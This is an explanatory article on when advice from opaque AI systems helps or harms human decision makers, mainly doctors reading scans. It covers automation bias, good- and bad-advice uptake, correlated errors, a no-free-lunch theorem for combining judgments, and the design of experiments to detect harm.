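# When an Opaque AI Advisor Makes a Decision Maker's Judgment Worse

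## What an opaque AI advisor is, and what it means for advice to make judgment worse

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer or action to a person who makes the final decision. Doctors consult such systems about scans, analysts use them to summarise intelligence reports, and military staffs use them to pick out targets. An advisor is opaque if the person cannot inspect how it arrived at its advice or tell how reliable the advice is in the case at hand. People usually adopt an advisor because they expect that good advice won't make their decisions worse. Psychologists began testing that expectation in flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers have since tested it on radiologists, army cadets and members of the public using a chatbot. The expectation does not always hold, and whether it holds in a given study depends partly on what the researchers compare.

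The discussion below uses one simple example. A doctor reads a chest scan and sees a small shadow that she takes for an old scar. A program has processed the same image, and the screen shows only the word "cancer" next to it. She can keep her reading or change it.

In theory, advice cannot make a doctor's decisions worse, because a doctor who knew exactly how informative the advice was could give it the right weight, or ignore it if it was uninformative. Real doctors don't know this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of advice into two parts. For common measures of error, such as squared error, the person's improvement equals the value of the new information in the advice minus a penalty for using it badly. When the penalty is larger than the value, the person decides worse with the advice than the same person would without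 it. From here on, "harm" means only this.

### What the doctor cannot see

Hidden reasoning is the most familiar kind of opacity. The program is typically a neural network, which turns an image's pixels into a score through a very large number of small calculations, none of which a radiologist would recognise as a step in a diagnosis. If a colleague had called the shadow cancer, the doctor could ask which feature worried him, and perhaps find that he had mistaken a blood vessel for a nodule. She can't question the program in this way to catch a specific mistake.

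People can live with hidden reasoning if they know when to trust the result, as most of us do with a thermometer, so unknown reliability is a separate problem. The doctor needs to know how often the program is right about shadows like this one. A published accuracy of, say, 90% is an average over many scans, and the program could be nearly perfect on large tumours and very poor on small scars. A confidence score helps if it has calibration (a stated 80% turns out right eight times in ten) and discrimination (confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones). *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment in which every AI advisor was right 66% of the time, but some had better discrimination than others. The better the discrimination, the more often participants with advice did better than both their own first answers and the AI.

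Unknown overlap gets less attention. It means that the doctor does not know how much of the information behind the advice she already has. Amin and colleagues give an example showing how much this can matter. A disease affects one patient in a thousand, and the doctor and the program each catch 70% of true cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one puts the chance of disease at only 6.5%. Two flags put it at 83.1% if the two judgments rest on independent evidence. If the program just reproduced the doctor's own reading, its flag would add nothing and the chance would stay at 6.5%. A doctor who does not know how far the evidence overlaps cannot tell where between those two figures her patient's chance of disease lies.

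Amin and colleagues measure overlap as the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues and a doctor has already considered eight of them, the overlap is 0.8. The typical mistake is to treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation, and so count the shared evidence twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. In their model, someone who makes this mistake still gains from advice when overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes her judgment worse and only a strong one improves it. At high overlap, it is best to let either the person or the AI decide alone.

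Radiologists do seem to make this mistake in practice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without predictions from a program that was more accurate than 78% of them. (Accuracy here meant agreement with five experienced chest radiologists, since most of these conditions have no definitive test.) On average, the predictions did not improve diagnoses. Diagnoses got better when the program was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the program too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same image. The paper shows that someone who only underweights good advice still does better than they would without it, but someone who ignores the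 shared evidence can do worse on some cases.

Low overlap between human and AI errors can make their combined judgment more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that mixed people and AI systems did better than either kind alone, because people and machines made different errors.

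### Why a written explanation may leave all of this in place

A program's reasoning may stay hidden even if it writes out its reasons. Suppose the screen now reads "cancer: irregular margin, 9 mm, upper lobe". This text is another output of the program, and it can be a good account of why a radiologist might suspect cancer without describing the computation that produced the word "cancer". It may also reveal little about the program's reliability, since a fluent system can write an equally convincing line for a wrong diagnosis. And it does little to show how the program's information overlaps with the doctor's, because it lists features she has probably seen already and leaves out information the program never had, such as a scan from five years ago with the same shadow on it.

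Experiments give some support to this worry. Amin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that explanations do not appear to reduce overreliance and that in some studies they increased it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, attribute this to the persuasive power of explanations. They prefer explanations that show the user how far to rely on a particular output, or that lay out alternative hypotheses. An explanation is also more promising if it points to something the doctor can check for herself, such as a marked spot on the image.

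### Worse than what?

The most direct baseline is the person alone. Advice causes harm when the person does worse with it than without it, so this comparison shows whether to switch the advisor on for this doctor. Comparing the advised person with the AI alone shows whether the person should have left the decision to the AI. Doing worse than the AI alone is a shortfall, which can be large even when the advice causes no harm. The strictest baseline is the person or the AI alone, whichever does better, and a pair that beats it has achieved complementarity.

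Whether advice appears to help or harm judgment can depend on the comparison, as figures from Campagner and colleagues show. In one of their data sets, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans, saw the output of a simulated AI system, and then gave a final answer. The radiologists were right 76% of the time on their own and 77% with the AI's advice, while the AI was right 80% of the time. A hospital would therefore see a gain of one percentage point over its radiologists working alone, but a loss of three points compared with using the AI's answers directly, so complementarity is absent.

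In the counts behind those percentages, the radiologist was at first wrong and the AI right in 284 readings. The radiologist switched to the correct answer in 46 of these, a good-advice uptake of 16%. In another 223 readings, the radiologist was at first right and the AI wrong. The radiologist gave up the correct answer in 21 of these, a bad-advice uptake of 9%. The net effect of advice depends mainly on these two rates and on how often each situation occurs.

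Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical data sets. In all seven, doctors did better with AI advice than the same doctors did without it, but they outperformed the AI itself in only three. The doctors always worked commit-first, meaning that they recorded a judgment before they saw the advice. This allows a clean before-and-after comparison, but it may also make doctors less easily swayed by the advice, so the gains may not carry over to clinics where doctors see the advice from the start.

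Much of the pessimism about human–AI teams comes from comparing them with the better of the two partners working alone, which is the strictest baseline. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, by MIT Sloan's count, and found that combinations did significantly worse on average than the better partner. This shows a lack of complementarity, but it doesn't show that advice usually harms people. The AI alone is also not always a real option. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved by the US Food and Drug Administration for clinical decisions typically support a human rather than operate autonomously. Where a person must sign the report, the person alone remains the baseline for deciding whether to offer advice, and a shortfall against the AI alone is a reason to improve how the person uses it.

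The remaining baseline is a person with an ordinary aid, such as a reference book or a search engine. Few people make decisions without any aid, so this baseline is often the closest match to what the advisor would replace. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with their usual resources, or with those resources plus GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023. The median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above both groups. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the scores are dated, but the design is still worth understanding. The trial shows that adding GPT-4 to the usual resources made little difference, but because every physician had those resources, it cannot show whether GPT-4 would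 have helped a physician with no other aid.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 people in the UK on medical scenarios and concluded that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment than with a chatbot. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, so this result too is about older models.

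### Automation bias and its relatives

Automation bias is reliance on automated advice beyond what its accuracy warrants. The idea comes from cockpit research. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) recounts a 1992 simulation by Kathleen Mosier and co-workers in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots with an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later studied pilots in highly automated cockpits and defined the bias as errors that arise when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

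The errors come in two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the doctor changes "scar" to "cancer" because of the word on the screen, although an old scan in the file shows the same shadow. In an error of omission, a person misses something the system did not flag, as when the screen stays blank and the doctor overlooks a tumour at the edge of the image that she would have found by herself. People may be especially ready to accept a result when the program flags nothing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of a deployed system for detecting blood clots in the lungs, found that radiologists accepted negative results more readily than positive ones. That pattern alone does not prove bias, since negative results may deserve more trust.

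Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates the two errors and compares how often one of them occurs with and without an aid. Eighty students flew simulated flights with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The experimenters told them that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always accurate. The experimenters also included seeded errors, which are failures of the advice deliberately placed in a test to see who goes along with them. The aid stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

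Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 events on average, and students without it to 83.68. On the six events without an announcement, students with the aid missed 2.44 and the others missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. The aid helped overall because it seldom failed. By subtraction, it led to about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed.

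Researchers disagree about the cause of automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe two accounts, one in which people use the machine's cue to save the effort of searching for themselves, and another in which they trust the machine too much. Skitka's students fit the first account better, because they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was 94%, and still failed to check it. But those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, so attitudes toward the machine probably matter as well. Jovchevski and colleagues also count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available, so a doctor who made a mistake by following a program with a good record, with nothing else to go on, was just unlucky.

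People show the opposite fault, algorithm aversion, when they reject automated advice they would do better to follow. A doctor who once saw the program mistake a rib for a tumour may dismiss its next ten warnings, even if nine of them are right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe a military case from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

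Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on the final judgment. If the doctor sees "cancer" before she opens the scan, she may start from malignancy and settle on "probably malignant" for a shadow that she would otherwise have called harmless. Some movement toward good advice is reasonable, but it becomes a fault when she moves further than the evidence behind the suggestion justifies.

Cognitive overload occurs when the task and the advice together demand more attention than a person has, as when a doctor with forty scans to read before noon must also judge six program alerts on each. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people, including experts, grow complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this. Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is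 happening, what it means and what is likely to come next. A doctor on night duty who opens only the scans the program flagged can judge each one correctly and still not notice that a patient further down the list is getting worse.

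## How to work out whether the advice helps or hurts

Take a decision with only two options, "cancer" or "not cancer". The doctor gives her answer, sees the program's answer and may then switch. If the two answers agree, she has no reason to change hers. If they disagree, one of them must be right, so a switch either repairs a mistake or creates one. The net effect of the advice is the repairs minus the new mistakes:

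change in accuracy = P(person wrong, AI right) × *r* − P(person right, AI wrong) × *m*

Here P is the share of all cases in which that combination occurs, *r* is good-advice uptake and *m* is bad-advice uptake. Some papers use RAIR, which corresponds to *r*, and RSR, which corresponds to 1 − *m*. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) credit these measures to Schemmer and co-workers in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

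Suppose the doctor is right on 80% of scans and the program on 85%. Their errors are independent, so the program is as accurate on the scans she misreads as on the rest. She accepts half of the program's correct advice when she is wrong (*r* = 0.5) and 30% of its wrong advice when she is right (*m* = 0.3). Out of 1,000 scans, she misreads 200. The program is right on 170 of these, so she corrects 85. She reads the other 800 correctly, but the program is wrong on 120 of them, and she changes 36 to the wrong answer. The net gain is 49 scans, which raises her accuracy from 80% to 84.9%.

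That is one scan in a thousand short of the program's own 85%. She correctly overrules the program on 84 scans, but she sticks to her own wrong answer on 85 scans where it is right. Campagner and colleagues prove a general rule for cases where the person never abandons an answer that the AI shares. The pair is more accurate than either partner alone exactly when the person overrules the AI correctly more often than wrongly, and the AI's advice corrects more of the person's answers than it spoils.

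Now suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the program's accuracy drops to 60%, while the doctor's habits stay the same. The advice leads her to correct 60 scans she would have misread, but also to misread 96 she would have got right. It now does more harm than good, and her accuracy falls to 76.4%.

Harm begins where repairs and spoiled answers balance. With independent errors, this break-even point has a simple form:

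AI's odds of being right = person's odds of being right × *m* / *r*

The doctor's odds of being right are 4 to 1 (80% against 20%), and *m*/*r* is 0.6, so the program needs odds of 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 to 1, or an accuracy of about 70.6%. If she accepted good and bad advice equally often, the program would have to be at least as accurate as she is. If urging her to trust the program more raises *r* and *m* in the same proportion, the required accuracy stays the same and only the size of the gain or loss increases.

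An AI can therefore help a selective person even if it is less accurate than they are. In one of Campagner and colleagues' data sets, 21 endoscopists judged video clips of colorectal lesions. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time, but the endoscopists' final answers were right 80% of the time. Calculated from the published counts, their good-advice uptake was 77% and their bad-advice uptake was 36%.

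People may not notice when an advisor becomes so unreliable that its advice hurts more than it helps. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a study of cockpit alerts, reviews earlier work that puts this threshold at around 75% reliability for diagnostic aids. Below it, people sometimes kept relying on an aid they would have done better to ignore.

The advice can also help overall but hurt on one kind of scan. Suppose the program's 85% accuracy averages 90% on five-sixths of the scans and 60% on the rest, perhaps the ones with small scars, and the doctor is right 80% of the time on both kinds. Her accuracy still rises by 4.9 points overall, but it falls by 3.6 points on the scans with small scars.

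### When the person and the AI make the same mistakes

The original example makes the generous assumption that the doctor's and the program's errors are independent, so both are wrong on 30 of 1,000 scans. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 100, with their separate accuracies unchanged. The program can then correct her on 100 scans instead of 170 and mislead her on 50 instead of 120. She corrects 50 of her errors, changes 15 right answers to wrong ones, and ends with 83.5% accuracy.

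Each additional shared error removes one chance to repair a mistake and one chance to spoil a right answer, so on average it reduces the number of correct answers by *r* − *m*, or 0.2 here. The extra overlap also raises the break-even point from 70.6% to about 74.7%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would be right 97% of the time with independent errors, but only 90% with the overlap.

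Measurements show that human and AI errors overlap. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments on 3,957 items, including factual questions and the detection of deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. The majority answer of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Only the people were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. If the errors had been independent, that score would have been about 87%, so the overlap removed about nine points of possible gain. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for people and a model, and higher, at 0.60, for Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

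The overlap is hard to remove. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that people and language models make positively correlated errors on forecasting tasks. The researchers prompted the models to correct human errors, to reason as contrarians or to use different information, but only one of twelve combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. A better AI may not help much either. In Amin and colleagues' model, the overlap in information stays roughly constant as an AI improves, as long as it draws on a fixed pool of sources.

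### What the formula leaves out

The formula needs a first answer. If the program's verdict is already on the screen when the doctor opens the scan, she never forms an unaided judgment, and *r* and *m* have no meaning. One can still compare people with and without advice, separately for the cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. Shi and colleagues' figures allow this. In one condition, people saw three candidate answers from Sonnet with reasons. Compared with unaided people, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher where the model was right and 16.1 points lower where it was wrong. Weighted by how often each occurred, that is a gain of 4.8 points and a loss of 5.6, which accounts for the overall drop from 62.5% to 61.7%. (The groups came from separate studies without random assignment, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.)

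*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that people distinguished only weakly between right and wrong suggestions when the model had low confidence, which is when they most need to. On these items, people who saw the model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

The formula also fails to account for omissions. It takes the doctor's unaided accuracy as fixed, but she may search a scan less carefully because she knows the program will check it too. If she then misses a tumour that the program also misses, the records will contain two matching answers and no sign of bad advice. Only a comparison with doctors who work without the program would reveal the loss.

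People also change answers that the AI shares, although the formula assumes they don't. In another of Campagner and colleagues' data sets, doctors rated endoscopy videos for bleeding risk. The formula gives a gain of 5.8 points, but the actual gain was 4.9. In 53 of 5,149 readings, a doctor dropped a right answer after seeing that the AI had given the same one, and in only four readings a doctor dropped a wrong answer that the AI shared.

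With more than two options, the doctor and the program can disagree and both be wrong. For example, the doctor may say "scar" and the program may output "cancer" when the patient has tuberculosis. Switching to the program's answer would then replace one error with another, although the disagreement might prompt the doctor to think again and find the right answer.

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, even though some errors harm patients more than others. Suppose that over 1,000 scans an advisor prevents 20 false alarms and causes five missed cancers. Accuracy rises by 1.5 percentage points. But if a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the advisor has prevented 20 units of harm and caused 50. Working out the formula separately for patients with and without the disease, and weighting the results by the harm each type of error does, accounts for this difference.

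*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of clinicians' speed and found an average difference of 0.4 minutes. The uncertainty ranged from about four minutes saved to five minutes lost, so this evidence doesn't justify assuming that advice saves time.

### What experiments find on average

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covers experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after input from an AI. The meta-analysis reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

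Most of those AI systems are now outdated. They were largely image and text classifiers, and the experimenters simulated some of them. A newer synthesis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. AI agents search for studies, extract the data and update the results. In October 2026, the results drew on 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, but only 171 of these effect sizes allow a comparison with the AI alone.

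| Person with AI, compared with | 2024: all results | 2024: AI stronger alone | 2024: person stronger alone | 2026: generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person alone | +0.64 | +0.73 | +0.39 | +0.53 |
| the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.53 | +0.39 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with the AI than without it in both the older and the newer studies. In the 2024 data, people with the AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner. The average difference between the two in that data, regardless of which partner was stronger, was +0.30, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

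These averages are a poor guide to any particular advisor, because results varied widely between experiments. In the 2024 data, the pair beat both partners in 140 of 315 accuracy results on decision tasks (44%). The gain over the person alone may also be inflated. In both syntheses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), another meta-analysis, found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias.

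Part of the difference between strong and weak AI is arithmetic, because a stronger AI leaves a person fewer mistakes to repair and sets a higher bar for the pair to clear. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that skill matters as well, because people who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust advice about it. They point to an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. If errors were independent, no single pair of values for *r* and *m* could produce both results, so participants were probably more selective about when to trust the AI on birds. But this is one experiment, and it doesn't show that skill was the reason.

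The evidence on remedies is thinner. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, and explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect of explanations, and the 2026 meta-analysis of explanations found that they added little to advice given without them. *AutoAnalysis* also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, so its result on explanations justifies running an experiment but not redesigning a product. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that people may learn when to trust an AI if they get feedback, and that experiments need to give them the chance to do so.

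### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, no rule for combining a doctor's opinion with a program's is safe to use everywhere, except always following the same one of the two.

Peng and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions scored by the share of right answers. Each partner states a probability, and both are assumed to be perfectly calibrated, which most doctors and programs can't be expected to be. A rule turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no, using no other information and no randomness. They call a rule reliable if it does at least as well as the *less* accurate partner in every possible population of cases. This is a very weak requirement, yet they prove that every reliable rule follows the same partner in every case, except possibly when the other is completely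 certain. Averaging the probabilities is therefore not reliable, and neither is following the more confident partner.

An example built on their method shows why. Of eleven patients, two are healthy and nine have cancer. The doctor can't distinguish the two healthy patients from eight of those with cancer, so she gives all ten an 80% chance of cancer. She is certain that the ninth cancer patient has it. The program can't distinguish the two healthy patients from that ninth cancer patient, so it gives those three a 33% chance and the other eight a 100% chance. Both sets of estimates are perfectly calibrated. Working alone, the doctor diagnoses cancer in everyone and gets nine patients right. The program alone classifies its three uncertain patients as healthy, so it misses one cancer and gets ten right.

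The doctor could also follow whoever is more confident. On the two healthy patients, the doctor is 80% sure of cancer and the program is only 67% sure of health, so the doctor's answer is used and both diagnoses are wrong, leaving nine of 11 right. If we add eleven more patients with the roles reversed, the doctor and the program would each get 19 of 22 right alone, but following the more confident one gets only 18 right. A doctor who used this rule would therefore do worse with the advice than without it.

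Calibration only describes each partner's record separately. The doctor's 80% predictions are right eight times in ten overall, but in this example they are never right when the program's prediction is 33%. The general proof works the same way. Wherever a rule departs from one partner, Peng and colleagues construct a population on which the rule does worse than that partner and no better than the other. If the rule departs from each partner somewhere, they mix two such populations, and the rule does worse than both.

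The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that such populations are common. But it does mean that good results at one hospital don't guarantee good results at the next, even if the doctors there combine opinions in exactly the same way and everyone is calibrated.

The theorem also leaves several ways to avoid the problem. Someone with records of how the two partners' answers relate to the outcomes could learn that 80% from the doctor and 33% from the program means a healthy patient, and would get all 22 right. Knowing that the partners are independent also helps, which is why a majority vote of independent, better-than-chance jurors beats a single juror. One partner can decide by default, with the other overruling only when it is certain. A doctor can also look at the scan again, whereas the rules in the theorem use only the two numbers.

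Changing the task also helps. If the score is squared error instead of the share of right answers, averaging the person's and the AI's probabilities never does worse than the less accurate of the two. The theorem doesn't obviously extend to decisions with more than two options, or to advice in the form of a shortlist. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a method in which a person proposes a set of possible answers and the AI revises it, with limits on how often it may remove a correct one. In its tests, the revised sets outperformed those of either partner alone. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends such limits to repeated exchanges. In an experiment, crowdworkers recovered the right answer more often when the AI had a stricter requirement to supply answers they had missed.

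## How to run a test that can detect harm

A hospital can't learn from published averages whether a program helps its own doctors with its own scans, so it has to run a test. A few design choices determine whether that test can detect harm.

### Who works with the AI and who works without it

To detect harm, the test needs some people who work without the advice. The simplest version randomly assigns doctors to read the same scans with or without the program. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), for example, physicians scored 62.3% unassisted and 74.6% with AI suggestions. The researchers also tracked how often physicians followed wrong suggestions, so they could look for harm that the overall gain could hide.

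Keeping AI away from the unassisted group takes some care, now that search engines show AI answers above their results. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, compared physicians who had GPT-4o with physicians who had only conventional resources. The trial's registry entry, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among medical doctors*, gives "Google without AI Overviews" as an example of a resource the second group could use.

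Researchers should also record the AI's own answers. This takes almost no extra work, and without those answers they can't identify the cases where people do better than the AI. In the Pakistani trial, GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. But LUMS, the Lahore university where the team works, reports that physicians beat the AI in 31% of cases, and that these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seems to have missed.

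Some studies test each doctor before and after the advice instead of comparing separate groups. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice in one day, first without a language model's help and then with it. This design removes differences in skill between groups, but part of any improvement may come from thinking about a case again. Adding a control group that diagnoses the cases twice without advice would measure that part.

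### Whether people answer before they see the advice

Only a commit-first test can measure good-advice and bad-advice uptake (*r* and *m*). *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) included a group who classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal before they saw the AI's recommendation, and treated the first answer as an unassisted baseline. This baseline will be too low if people try less hard on the first answer than they would if no AI recommendation were coming.

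Answering first can also change how people use the advice. A hospital that plans to show the program's advice from the start should therefore test that arrangement, even though it won't be able to measure *r* and *m*. The most informative test has a group with no AI, a group that sees the advice immediately and a group that answers before seeing it.

### Where the wrong advice comes from

Natural errors are realistic, but they are rare and tend to fall on difficult cases. Researchers can seed errors to make them more frequent, but if they attach the errors to particular cases, those cases may also be harder than the rest. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, physicians and medical students judged images of eardrums with advice from an invented AI that was right on 18 images and wrong on three. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% without the advice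 to 75% with it. They did much worse on the three images with wrong advice than on the other 18, but they had also done worse on those three without any advice, so the gap between the two sets exaggerates the harm done by the wrong advice.

The remedy is to choose at random, separately for each reader, which scans come with right advice, wrong advice or no advice. Each scan then appears in all three conditions across the group of readers, so differences in difficulty between scans cancel out. Researchers have randomised advice this way with both imagery analysts and doctors.

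A seeded error should also resemble the program's real mistakes. Wrong answers it has given on similar scans are safer to use than invented ones, which may be easier or harder to spot. The order of right and wrong advice matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and co-workers in which the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The opening is realistic, because most real users have already had a long run of good advice, but the 30% error rate afterwards probably isn't.

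### Who takes part, and what they know

The participants should be the people who will use the advisor. The orthopaedic study left out junior physicians, so a hospital can't use it to predict how its trainees would fare. Stakes are harder to reproduce, because no patient suffers when a volunteer misreads a written case. Researchers can pay for good decisions, but then they have to choose what counts as good and tell the participants. A doctor who earns the same for avoiding a false alarm as for finding a cancer has no reason to treat the cancer as more important.

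Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that many experiments leave out information that participants need and then blame them for deciding badly. They ask whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers provided. In their example, people use a program that predicts delays to decide whether to book flights. The researchers tell them that the program is right 80% of the time and show a confidence score for each flight, but don't say how often flights are delayed or whether the score takes account of which answer the program gave. Even a perfectly rational person couldn't calculate the chance of a delay from this. If participants follow wrong predictions, the researchers can't say that participants relied on the program too much, because nobody has established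 how much reliance was right.

Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. The framework applied to 39 of them, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition to identify the best decision, and only seven scored answers by the same rule they used to reward participants.

Despite this criticism, Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that access to an AI raised or lowered accuracy, whatever the participants knew. Researchers need the extra information to attribute a loss to biased judgment. It also lets them investigate where the loss arose. A doctor may start with wrong beliefs about how common cancer is, misread the program's output, give it the wrong weight, or reach a sensible probability and then choose the wrong action.

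Researchers who plant errors in an AI's advice can easily mislead participants about its accuracy. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers often quoted an AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then showed participants cases on which its accuracy was different. A researcher who tells participants that a program is 90% accurate and then makes half its advice wrong does the same. It is better to state the program's accuracy on the test cases, or to let participants practise with feedback on cases with the same error rate. Both methods make the test less like ordinary work, where users seldom know the error rate. Hullman and colleagues concede that moving from any controlled experiment to the real world is "a leap of faith".

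### What to score

The main score should be the quality of the final decision, with each type of error weighted by the harm it does. Small differences in how quality is defined can affect whether the test detects harm. *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, a Japanese trial, let physicians list up to three diagnoses and counted the answer as correct if the right one was among them. A physician could therefore put a wrong suggestion first and still be scored as correct if the right diagnosis was also on the list. For work that unfolds over time, such as a night shift, the test should also measure situational awareness.

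A score for the final decision doesn't show how people used the advice. When the answers are numbers, researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a doctor first puts the chance of cancer at 20%, the program puts it at 80%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 30 of the 60 percentage points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice matches her first answer, and it can be extreme when the two are close. For example, a doctor who moves from 50% to 55% after advice of 51% gets a weight of 5.

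Weight of advice picks up movement that *r* and *m* miss. If the doctor raises her estimate from 20% to 45% but only diagnoses cancer above 50%, her diagnosis stays the same and neither uptake rate counts the change. But weight of advice doesn't separate good advice from bad, as *r* and *m* do. Suppose that the doctor's and the program's estimates have independent errors that average zero, and that she always gives the program a weight of 0.6. If its estimates are as accurate as hers, her average squared error falls by 48%. If its average squared error is three times hers, her average squared error rises by 24%. We can only find out whether the advice helped or harmed her by comparing her estimates with the truth.

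"Overreliance" has a similar problem, because papers define it differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a survey, finds three common views of reliance. The traditional view counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person would have made the same mistake alone. The other two also use the person's first answer, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains. One uses proportions such as *r*, and the other uses odds ratios to measure how strongly the AI pulls the final decision towards a right or a wrong answer.

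*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates how often people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This distinction resolves a contradiction in how people usually describe reliance. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who study the individual errors often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much.

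The doctor from the earlier example got 849 of 1,000 scans right, one fewer than the program alone. Someone who always knew whom to believe would have got 970. She and the program disagreed on 290 scans, and she sided with it on 121 of those (42%). Someone who sided with the program equally often, but always on the right scans, would have got 921. She therefore lost 49 scans by siding with the program too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She lost another 72 by siding with it on the wrong scans, which they call discrimination loss. They express both as a share of the largest possible gain over the better partner, here 120 scans, which gives 0.41 and 0.60. Urging this doctor to trust the program more would not address her discrimination loss, which is the larger of the two.

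The figure of 970 is an upper limit, because a scan may not show which of the two is right. Guo and colleagues estimate a more cautious figure by grouping similar cases and calculating how well a person could do if they knew only the record for each group. Their method assumes that the person chooses between two answers, so it doesn't fit a doctor who responds to a disagreement by finding a third diagnosis.

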